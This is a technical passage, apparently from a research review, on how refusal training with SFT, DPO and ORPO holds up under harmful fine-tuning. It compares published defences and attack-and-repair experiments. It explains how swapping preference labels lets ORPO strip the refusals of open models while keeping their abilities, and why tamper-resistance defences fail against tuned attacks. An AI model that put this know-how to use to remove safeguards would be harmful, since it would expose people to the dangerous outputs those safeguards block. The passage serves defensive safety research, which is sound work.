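Two further studies change the objective more substantially. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers to mathematics or coding problems and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Across several models and five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 points after RLVR and rose by 25 points after SFT.

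The comparison isn't matched, because the two SFT models were reasoning models that other groups had trained on different data, which could again explain much of the gap. The RLVR average also includes mathematics models that gave harmful answers very often even before RLVR. For a 32-billion-parameter chat model that already refused most requests, RLVR raised the rate of harmful answers on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts from 9.9% to 15.7%. That is still far less damage than in the SFT models built on the same chat model, which had rates of 27.5% and 50.3%.

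Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. They treat an answer as following one of several possible paths $r$, with a probability of success $g(r)$ and a probability of being safe $s(r)$. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies each path's original probability by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in average safety is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

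If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. For a harmful request, every answer earns a mathematics reward of zero, so $w$ is constant and the covariance is zero. But the formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In a real model, the same weights answer both mathematics problems and harmful requests, so training on mathematics can change how the model responds to harmful requests. The theory leaves out this effect, which is how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

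DPO on everyday preferences can weaken refusals too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports the effect of training SFT models with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell by an average of 9.1 points across three test sets. It fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and by 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The average fall was smaller, at 6.8 points, for models whose final stretch of pretraining had included safety-related text. Most people voting on chat answers are judging which one is more useful, so a contrastive loss on their votes does little to keep refusals probable. Fine-tuning with ORPO on ordinary preference pairs may weaken refusals in the same way if none of the rejected answers are unsafe.

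## Does safety trained with a contrastive term survive harmful fine-tuning?

Nobody appears to have trained refusals with SFT, DPO and ORPO and then put all three models through the same harmful fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead varied the objective of later, harmless training, and Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's objective. Related experiments suggest that a contrastive term may delay the loss of refusals but doesn't prevent it.

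### Why a low attack success rate need not last

A model that almost never gives a harmful answer can still be easy to retrain. A toy model illustrates why, though it doesn't describe a real network. It has one harmful request and two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful answer. Each answer has a score, and $z$ is the refusal's lead. The probability of the harmful answer is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

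An attacker trains the model on the harmful answer with the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log p = \log(1+e^{z})$. The slope of this loss is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to 1 whenever the refusal is far ahead. The attacker's training therefore pushes hardest on the models that look safest. If gradient descent takes very small steps and acts directly on the gap, the time it needs to close the gap is

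$$T(z) = \int_0^{z} (1+e^{-u})\,du = z + 1 - e^{-z}$$

Raising the gap from 4 to 8 cuts harmful answers about fiftyfold, from 1.8% to 0.03%, but the attack takes only 1.8 times as long, up from 5.0 to 9.0 units of time. This is because the probability of a harmful answer falls exponentially with the gap, while the time needed to remove the refusal grows roughly in proportion to it.

The same method gives the time a developer needs to open the gap from zero. SFT on the refusal pushes with strength $1/(1+e^{z})$, which falls quickly as the refusal becomes probable. DPO's strength is $\beta/(1+e^{\beta z})$, which for $\beta = 0.1$ starts out weaker but falls much more slowly.

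| Gap | Harmful answers | Attacker's time to close it | SFT's time to open it | DPO's time to open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 5.0 | 58 | 89 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 9.0 | 2,988 | 203 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 13.0 | 162,766 | 352 |

DPO reaches large gaps with far less training than SFT, which is one way a contrastive loss could produce a much lower attack success rate (ASR). The time an attack takes depends only on the size of the gap, not on which loss produced it. ORPO is barely faster than SFT here because, with only two answers, raising the probability of one already lowers the probability of the other. With a weight of 0.1, ORPO reaches a gap of 4 in about 57 units of training, compared with 58 for SFT.

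A real model chooses among far more answers than the toy model does, so a contrastive term can have more effect. Training also changes the gap only indirectly, by adjusting weights that all requests share. An attacker who trains on some harmful requests usually weakens refusals of others too, but may also damage the model's abilities. The toy model holds fixed how the gap responds to further training, but a defence could in principle change this. Durable refusals may therefore be possible, but a very low attack success rate before harmful fine-tuning is weak evidence of them.

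### Contrastively trained models under attack

The closest published test involves SimPO, the purely contrastive method that compares average log-likelihoods. Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline for their defence, SDD (Self-Degraded Defense). They applied each defence to two versions of Llama-2-7B, one only pretrained and one a chat model, then fine-tuned each protected model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The other baselines included Booster and T-Vaccine, which disturb a model during safety training to prepare it for harmful data, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. The table gives the share of replies that received the worst harmfulness rating.

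| Starting model | Method | Before attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 26.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| | SimPO | 40.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| | T-Vaccine | 16.6% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| | Booster | 0% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| | SDD | 15.1% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Chat | None | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| | SimPO | 0% | 3.9% | 12.7% | 34.2% |
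| | TAR | 3.3% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| | SDD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SimPO seems to have slowed the attack on the chat model considerably. After ten examples, the harmfulness rate was 3.9% with SimPO and 50.0% for the untreated model, but the rate with SimPO rose to 34.2% after a hundred. The toy model predicts roughly this pattern for a wider gap. A constrained fine-tuning method that the paper calls DeepAlign followed a similar course, reaching 42.7%.

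SimPO gave the pretrained model no visible protection. Even before the attack, the SimPO-trained model was more harmful than the untreated one, so SimPO had evidently not taught it to refuse. Chen and colleagues don't say which preference pairs they used. We would need to know whether the pairs contrasted refusals with harmful answers to tell whether the chat model's resistance came from safety training.

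The rates are also less comparable than they look in the table. Every rate for Booster, T-Vaccine and TAR is, up to rounding, a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the researchers tested these methods on only 30 prompts. The margin of error would then be as much as 18 percentage points. SimPO's rates on the chat model fit a test with 330 prompts. The untreated chat model's first and last rates are identical to those that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so this row may come from the earlier paper, which used a somewhat different attack. If so, part of SimPO's apparent advantage could be due to the different attack.

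SimPO has no supervised term, so even with perfect measurements this experiment wouldn't settle whether ORPO resists harmful fine-tuning. It is still a reason to run the missing comparison, because a contrastive loss might make safety training last somewhat longer under attack.

SDD uses no contrastive term. Chen and colleagues paired about 8,000 harmful instructions with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help cyberbullying someone might be paired with a short biography of an author. They used a text-similarity model to find and replace any relevant answers, then trained on the pairs with plain SFT. The idea is that an attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers instead also makes good answers in general less likely, and so ruins the model. In a variant, each answer begins with an explicit refusal.

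After harmful fine-tuning, the SDD chat model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above chance. After harmless fine-tuning, it was 49.1%. But Chen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an unprotected model after the same attack, so some of the drop might have occurred without SDD.

The theoretical support for SDD is weaker than the experiment. The SDD paper states a theorem that harmful fine-tuning lowers general ability under some conditions, but the printed proof ends with an inequality that holds only if a sum of positive terms is negative, which is impossible. The paper's formulas do allow general ability to fall, for instance when the attack introduces many unreliable features and few useful ones, but the proof doesn't show that SDD training creates those conditions.

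### Two further cases

Refusals trained with DPO have failed even after fine-tuning on harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes using DPO to train Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuning it on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0% before the Alpaca fine-tuning to 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000. The paper reports a similarly sudden collapse in models that learned to refuse through SFT.

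If a hundred harmless examples can undo refusals trained with DPO, harmful examples should undo them easily. However, the researchers applied DPO to what they call the base model. If that model had only been pretrained, the Alpaca data was also its first training in following instructions, and would have changed it more than it would change a finished chat model. The experiment also did not test whether adding a supervised term during the DPO stage would have helped preserve the refusals.

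Llama 3 provides some evidence on a combined loss because its post-training included DPO with a supervised term, according to Meta's 2024 report. Hossain and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models after tampering and found similar refusal rates in both. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher for harmfulness, apparently because they wrote better answers. If Meta trained these versions as its report describes, training with a combined loss at industrial scale produced almost no refusal behaviour that could survive an attack.

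The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since Meta's post-training involved far more than safety and nobody has a version of the same model without the contrastive term. The Qwen3 family showed a different pattern. Its 4-billion-parameter post-trained model averaged 0.76 on the StrongREJECT scale after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained version. The other sizes showed similar differences. Some part of post-training may therefore give modest protection, but the results don't identify which part.

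### What the objectives change inside a model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared SFT, DPO and a method they call unlearning by looking at how each one changes a model's weights. The unlearning loss is the closest of the three to ORPO, because it has a supervised term and a separate penalty on the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \gamma \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

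Unlike ORPO's penalty, the second term doesn't fade once the chosen answer is far ahead.

Most of the experiments used small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some text to perform it on, and the combination determined whether the input counted as safe. In English, for example, "design" is safe when followed by "a bicycle" but not by "a bomb". The models learned to carry out the task if the input was safe and to answer with a special refusal token if it was unsafe. The researchers then checked several findings on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

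SFT, DPO and unlearning all made the model process safe and unsafe inputs differently, and DPO and unlearning separated them more strongly than SFT did. Jailbreaks were also harder to construct against models trained with those two methods, but against one DPO-trained model, the most effective type still succeeded 97.2% of the time and the least effective 31.5%. Successful jailbreaks produced internal activations much like those of safe inputs, so they barely triggered the refusal mechanism.

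That mechanism was a small addition to the existing weights. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change, then $\Delta W$ mostly produced outputs in directions that $W$ had barely used. It responded strongly to unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. Jain and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the change:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

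Increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 mainly changed how the model handled unsafe inputs. Increasing it beyond 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks, and the model still performed well on safe tasks. Some of SFT's disadvantage against the contrastive methods therefore came from how far training had moved the weights, rather than from learning a different kind of solution.

This may explain why a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can undo safety training. If safety training adds a small correction and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, later training only has to counteract that correction. Jain and colleagues tested jailbreak inputs, not further training, so extending their findings to durability is an inference.

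*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds that safety is entangled with general ability in a model's weights and activations, with no separate set of directions for safety alone. Jain and colleagues measured the change made by one stage of training, so both findings could be right. But a defender can't assume that there is a distinct safety component to lock in place. The 2025 paper reports the same entanglement in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned safety through DPO, so changing the objective made little difference, at least in a model of that size.

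### Why more safety training may not help

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that training on more safety data could make a model's refusals less resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others.

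Ji and colleagues call this rebound. They found it was stronger in larger models, comparing versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. This result is worse for defenders than that of the toy model, in which a wider gap always gives them at least a little more time.

Their explanation is that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its original length. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses a large pretraining dataset and a small safety dataset, and let $k$ be the ratio of their sizes. When a small amount $l$ of conflicting data is added, they derive

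$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a million times faster.

The formula depends on the sizes of the datasets, but not on how the developer taught the model to refuse. If it described real training, replacing SFT with ORPO would do little for durability. But the derivation assumes that one model fits all the data pooled together, whereas real models go through pretraining, safety training and attack in sequence. The formula also doesn't explain the rebound experiment very well. In the spring analogy, a larger safety dataset is a stiffer spring, which should move less under the same force.

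A second experiment tested whether it is easier to undo fine-tuning than to continue it. Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points during SFT and collected their answers to new prompts. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. This is consistent with a pull towards the original model, but the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

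None of this work directly tests contrastive safety training. Ji and colleagues used DPO only to reverse behaviour that SFT had already taught, and only on the tone of film reviews. Rebound still occurred. It also occurred when they trained the model on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so it is not specific to safety, which matters for repeated rounds of attack and repair.

### Defences built for the purpose

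Several methods try to prepare the model for an attack during safety training, beyond choosing which loss to use. Booster and T-Vaccine are based on the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representation of its safety examples. They add disturbances during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite such shifts.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, argue that these disturbances often conflict with the direction in which harmful training would push the model, and can inadvertently help it learn harmful behaviour. Their method makes each disturbance perpendicular to that direction. For a disturbance $v$ and a harmful gradient $g$, the standard way to do this is

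$$v_\perp = v - \frac{v \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

OASIS also concentrates training on the layers that matter most for safety. In tests on four models and three ordinary tasks (classifying sentiment, solving school mathematics problems and sorting news articles), it reduced the harmfulness score by about 60% compared with competing defences, while task performance remained stable. Tang and colleagues designed OASIS for fine-tuning services, so their results don't show that it protects a model anyone can download.

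TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) makes the most direct use of a contrastive loss. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. At each step, TAR simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run on a copy of the current model. It then computes the DPO loss on the attacked copy and uses the result to update the original:

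$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_{\text{attacked}})\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The second term preserves the model's answers to harmless prompts and keeps its internal activations on them close to those of the original model. TAR rewards a preference for refusal that survives an attack, whereas ordinary DPO rewards that preference only in the current model. TAR therefore tries to change how the gap responds to further training, which the toy model treats as fixed.

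*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested TAR against up to 26 simulated attackers with varying data, optimisers and other training choices. It reports that TAR withstood many attacks that defeated earlier safeguards, but was less consistent against LoRA-style training and some learning rates that were not in the simulations. A defence that learns from simulated attacks may not generalise to different ones.

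### When the attacker changes settings

Because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying until something works, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. They tested seven defences, including Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR and SDD, on three models with about 8 billion parameters. No defence held up against the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

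With either Booster or SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The result is particularly damaging for SDD, which is supposed to make a model's general ability collapse under such attacks. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that largely preserved general ability, so they had found ways to make the model harmful without that collapse. However, they used the defence's default settings, and other settings might have worked better.

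T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' accuracy on the test of general ability from around 40% to below 10%, yet their average harmfulness after the attack was at least 0.70. Its developers measured ability only after fine-tuning on a task, so they may not have intended the model to work well before that. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models.

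A version of TAR released by its developers did better, but it was much less accurate. It lowered the worst harmfulness score across all attacks by 0.12, but its accuracy was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and accuracy was 24% when graded by a judge model that allowed for this. With a second harmfulness judge, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for this version and 0.76 for the undefended model, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. Both judges use the StrongREJECT scale, on which a less capable model would score lower even if it refused no more often.

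The defences worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack's length and included very few harmful examples in its data, then tuned two of the defences against it. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A variant of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, every model with these tuned defences scored 0.82 or higher.

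Developers' own tests have tended to be too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. Hossain and colleagues did not test OASIS, so its 60% improvement has not yet been checked with the same kind of search.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues found that methods that require no further training could get harmful answers from models protected by TAR and a similar defence, because the models still had the underlying knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces another set of tools for testing models after their safeguards are removed, observes that developers have few ways to protect open weights, while attackers have many ways to compromise them. It also finds no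 public sign that leading developers of open-weight models test rigorously for this.

Even a defence that only delays the loss of refusals could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company can stop training early. Someone who has downloaded the weights can overcome the delay by training for longer.

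## What happens when the attacker uses the same objective?

An attacker can use ORPO to remove refusals just by swapping the labels in the preference pairs that would train them. Zhang and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods as attacks on four open models, then used the same methods to repair the damage. ORPO removed refusals most effectively on average, although its whole lead over ordinary LoRA training came from one model. DPO was usually better at restoring refusals. These experiments compare losses for attack and repair, but don't show how well any loss protects a model beforehand.

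### Swapping the labels

A preference loss contains no definition of safety and depends entirely on the labels, so an attacker can flip pairs to make the unsafe answer the preferred one. Developers' own preference data can also include pairs that prefer an unsafe answer over a safe one. *BSO* (2026) describes how SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, uses separate safety labels to find these pairs and flip them before training.

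The effect on the contrastive term is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the number inside the sigmoid, so that the term is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Swapping the labels changes the sign of $u$, and

$$-\log\sigma(-u) = -\log\sigma(u) + u$$

The original term pushes $u$ up with strength $\sigma(-u)$, and the swapped term pushes it down with strength $\sigma(u)$. These strengths add up to 1, so the swapped term's push gets stronger as the original term's push gets weaker.

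For ORPO, $u$ is the log odds ratio. If safety training has raised the odds ratio to 29.4 in favour of the refusal, the term pushes further towards refusal at only 3% of its full strength, but when an attacker swaps the labels, it pushes towards the harmful answer at 97%. For DPO, $u$ measures the change from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues used the model under attack as the reference, so $u$ started at zero and the term started at half strength, however firmly the model refused.

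ORPO's supervised term doesn't reverse in this way. It trains the model to imitate the harmful answer instead of the refusal.

The developer chose the labels in the jailbreak and harmless-data experiments, so ORPO's lower attack success rates there don't conflict with its success as an attack.

### Six attacks on four models

Zhang and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma-2, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of their methods use the supervised loss and differ only in what they train. These are LoRA; QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model; AdaLoRA, which gives more capacity to the matrices that matter most; and IA3, which trains only a few vectors that rescale activations. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, both use the same LoRA set-up. Comparing LoRA, DPO and ORPO therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of the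 loss.

The researchers then asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions from four public test sets, without using jailbreaks to disguise them. The table gives the share of replies that a majority of the three judge models classified as unsafe. The last row shows supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, for further comparison.

| Method | Llama-3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
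| Before the attack | 35.1% | 53.1% | 24.8% | 2.2% | 28.8% |
| LoRA | 73.6% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 8.9% | 59.0% |
| QLoRA | 68.2% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 11.0% | 54.7% |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0% | 72.6% | 49.3% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
| IA3 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 36.0% |
| DPO | 41.5% | 59.6% | 42.7% | 22.6% | 41.6% |
| ORPO | 75.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 73.7% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 51.3% | 71.1% |

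ORPO has the highest average because of Gemma-2. On the other three models, LoRA averaged 76% and ORPO 74%, a difference too small to matter because the judges agreed with human labels only 84% of the time. LoRA did serious damage to those three models with the fewest harmful examples. With ORPO, the damage grew more gradually as the researchers added data.

On Gemma-2, ORPO led DPO, the next best of the six methods, by 57 points. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain that gap, since the largest spread Cao and colleagues saw between random seeds was 26 points. The result also held with a second, smaller set of harmful training examples, where ORPO raised Gemma-2's unsafe replies from 2% to 54% and the other five methods again had little effect.

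The paper contradicts itself about DPO. It places DPO in a second tier of attacks with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, for which an appendix gives a range of 48% to 59%, but elsewhere it calls DPO largely ineffective. DPO's average of 41.6% is below that range and closer to IA3's average than to AdaLoRA's. "Largely ineffective" is fair for Llama-3.1 and Mistral, where DPO added about 6 points, but not for GLM-4 and Gemma-2, where it added 18 and 20 points.

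ORPO made the models give unsafe replies with little damage to their general abilities, which is what an attacker wants. Their average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense was 74.7 before the attack and 73.6 after ORPO. It fell to 68.5 after LoRA, partly because Llama-3.1 stopped following the answer format.

### Why did ORPO succeed on Gemma-2?

Zhang and colleagues argue that ORPO's contrastive term suppresses the refusal, while its supervised term supplies the text that replaces it. LoRA has only the supervised term, so some tendency to refuse remains. DPO has only the contrastive term, so the model becomes less likely to refuse but doesn't learn what to write instead.

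The Gemma-2 scores fit this account. LoRA added 7 points and DPO 20, while ORPO, which combines the two kinds of training, added 77. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found something similar when the goal was to teach refusals in Hausa, with supervised fine-tuning teaching a model how to word a refusal and DPO teaching it when to refuse. After supervised fine-tuning on human-written data, 32% of the model's replies to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality, but it refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut over-refusal to 11.0% while the model still refused every harmful prompt, but its Hausa became much worse, with about 95% of refusals rated low quality.

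However, the contrastive term can't be essential for breaking Gemma-2, because supervised fine-tuning of all the weights raised its unsafe replies to 51%. Gemma-2's resistance to LoRA may partly reflect how little LoRA changes the model. Cao and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, though they trained on harmless data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the objective was the key factor, because ORPO was a more effective attack on Gemma-2 than full fine-tuning while training less than 1% as many weights. That is reasonable for this model, but full fine-tuning was more effective than ORPO on Mistral and GLM-4. The supervised and preference runs also used different learning rates, so the objective wasn't the only difference between them.

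The reference model is another possible cause of DPO's weakness. DPO rewards only a change in the gap between the two answers relative to the reference model, so its loss can nearly vanish while the refusal is still more probable. ORPO's penalty stays high until the harmful answer is the better predicted one. But if this were the cause, DPO's repairs should also have been weak, and they were strong.

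Refusals are short, which may help an attacker who uses ORPO. Suppose a safety-trained model predicts the tokens of a 20-token refusal with an average probability of 0.9 and those of a harmful answer with 0.4. The attacker's odds ratio is then 0.07, and the contrastive push is at 93% of full strength, compared with 27% in the earlier worked example, where a developer trained the model to refuse. ORPO also averages over tokens, so if the developer's rejected answer has 200 tokens, each token's score gets about one thirty-fourth of the push that the attacker applies to each token of the refusal. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they suggest that the contrastive term may help attackers more than developers.

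### Evidence from the intermediate layers

To support their account, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model would produce if it stopped partway through its calculation. A language model turns its last layer's activations into token probabilities by multiplying them by an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations $h^{(l)}$ of an earlier layer $l$:

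$$p^{(l)} = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\bigr)$$

The researchers gave Gemma-2 a question about violence. In the original model, words of apology appeared from layer 27 through the last layer, 42. The LoRA version showed a similar pattern. In the DPO version, hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced the apologies. In the ORPO version, words connected with the violent act appeared from layer 30 onwards. The researchers conclude that ORPO overwrites the safety mechanism rather than just suppressing it.

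One question can illustrate this claim but can't establish it, because another might produce a different pattern and the researchers report no averages over many questions. The late layers are also close to the output, so they should largely match the model's answer. The test scores already showed that the LoRA version usually refuses and the ORPO version usually complies.

The logit lens also cannot distinguish overwriting from suppression. If the attacked model kept its refusal mechanism intact but failed to trigger it, the lens would still show harmful words in the late layers. Running the lens on hundreds of questions would show whether the pattern is typical. Patching activations from the original model into the attacked one would test the mechanism better, because it could show whether the layers after the patch still turn the right signal into a refusal.

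Separating the effects of the two terms requires a different experiment. Researchers could train Gemma-2 on the same pairs with ORPO's supervised term alone, its contrastive term alone, and both together, at matched learning rates.

### Restoring refusals

Realignment matters to anyone who wants to deploy a model that a third party has modified. Zhang and colleagues applied each of the six methods to the versions of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 produced by each attack. They used 950 preference pairs sampled from SafeRLHF and 500 from HH-RLHF, both public datasets.

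DPO restored the most safety in Llama-3.1, except after attacks with LoRA or QLoRA. With SafeRLHF, it also reduced the model's general abilities more than the other methods. Gemma-2's abilities stayed stable after every repair. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a loss similar to Llama-3.1's in ordinary safety training, where a Mistral model's score on general tasks fell from 48.3% to 41.5% after DPO.

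When an attack had failed to change Gemma-2 much, realigning it with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made it less safe. All three train the model to imitate the chosen answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that in public preference data a chosen answer is only less harmful than the rejected one. Such an answer needn't be a refusal, so imitating it could well weaken a model that already refused nearly everything it should. Providers therefore shouldn't apply safety training to every incoming model as a precaution without testing the model before and after.

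The quality of the chosen answers may also explain why ORPO was worse at repairing models than at attacking them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term overfits to the wording of the safety data, while DPO learns the preference behind it. But in a later experiment they repaired Llama-3.1 with ORPO on their own attack data, swapping the labels so that explicit refusals were the chosen answers. This worked better than either public dataset, so ORPO can evidently restore refusals when it has clear ones to imitate. They didn't run DPO on the same data, and its advantage over ORPO might disappear there.

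A contrastive term may not be necessary for repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models with plain supervised fine-tuning on a single refusal. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the ASR of Llama-3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to 0%. For a Qwen model, the repair lowered the ASR from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below its level before the attack. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, though it dropped when the researchers used more refusals.

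They explain this by showing that different refusals train the model in much the same way, so one example can stand in for many. In Llama-3.1, 20 directions account for 92% of the squared size of the gradient from one refusal, and these directions largely overlap with those from a whole batch. Their method lowers some models' ASR below its starting value, so it would be worth checking for over-refusal, which task scores can easily miss.

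In a later comparison, repairs of this kind didn't hold up against the largest attack. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3.1 and a newer Qwen model by fine-tuning all the weights on three harmful datasets of increasing size. With the smallest dataset, the single-refusal repair brought Llama's rate of safe replies to 100%. With the largest, Llama's rate was 13% with the repair and 11% without it, and Qwen's was 2% either way. The claim that one refusal is enough regardless of the scale of the attack is therefore too strong.

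Their own method, TRACE, prepares a repair in advance. The provider simulates harmful fine-tuning on its own data, which gives a series of increasingly damaged models $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ After each step of damage, it takes one step to improve a patch $\phi$, a small LoRA add-on, so as to lower the supervised loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t + \phi;\ \text{refusals and ordinary task data})$$

The finished patch has to work at many levels of damage. The provider then adds it to each customer's model without further training. Like TAR, TRACE simulates attacks, but it repairs a model after an attack instead of hardening it beforehand.

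With TRACE, 100% of replies were safe after fine-tuning on each of the three purely harmful datasets, for both models. When customers' data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, 94% to 100% of replies were safe, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. An older method, SafeDelta, matched or slightly beat TRACE on most of the mixed data but failed on the purely harmful sets. Neither *TRACE* nor *Safety at One Shot* compares its repair with DPO, so they can't show which loss repairs best. They do show that a supervised loss can restore much of a model's safety if the refusals are clear and the training accounts for different levels of damage.

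### Five rounds of attack and repair

A model on a public platform may pass through several hands, so Zhang and colleagues attacked and repaired Llama-3.1 five times in a row, using ORPO on both sides. Each round of training produced an add-on that they merged into the weights. After $n$ rounds, a weight matrix is

$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(\Delta W_k^{\text{attack}} + \Delta W_k^{\text{repair}}\bigr)$$

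Nothing in this procedure deletes an earlier change. A repair can only add another change that counteracts it.

With SafeRLHF as the repair data, attacks and repairs both gradually became less effective, so unsafe replies became less common after each attack and more common after each repair. General abilities declined modestly. HH-RLHF barely worked as repair data. It lowered the share of unsafe replies from 74% to 63% in the first round, but in later rounds the share settled at about 77% after attacks and repairs alike.

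The same narrowing occurred when the researchers used the attack data for repair with the labels swapped, so attack and repair weren't symmetric even with identical text. This is less surprising given that the strength of the contrastive term depends on the state of the model, even though swapping the labels reverses its direction, and that the supervised term trains the model to imitate a different answer in each case. One possible but untested reason for the narrowing is that, after a few rounds, the model has learned both answers to every training question. It might then switch between them with a smaller change to its weights, which would carry over less to new questions.

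The result seems to conflict with the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported, in which models with more safety training lost it faster. But Ji and colleagues varied the amount of safety data before a single attack, while Zhang and colleagues repeated rounds of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also used only one model and one loss in the five rounds, so the trend may not hold for others.

The decline in the attacks' effectiveness helps defenders little in practice, because an attacker who has the original weights can start from those instead of the repaired version. Defenders often have to work with a model that a third party has already changed. If the original model is still available and the third party's additions aren't valuable, going back to the original is safer than attempting a repair.

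### What providers of fine-tuning can check

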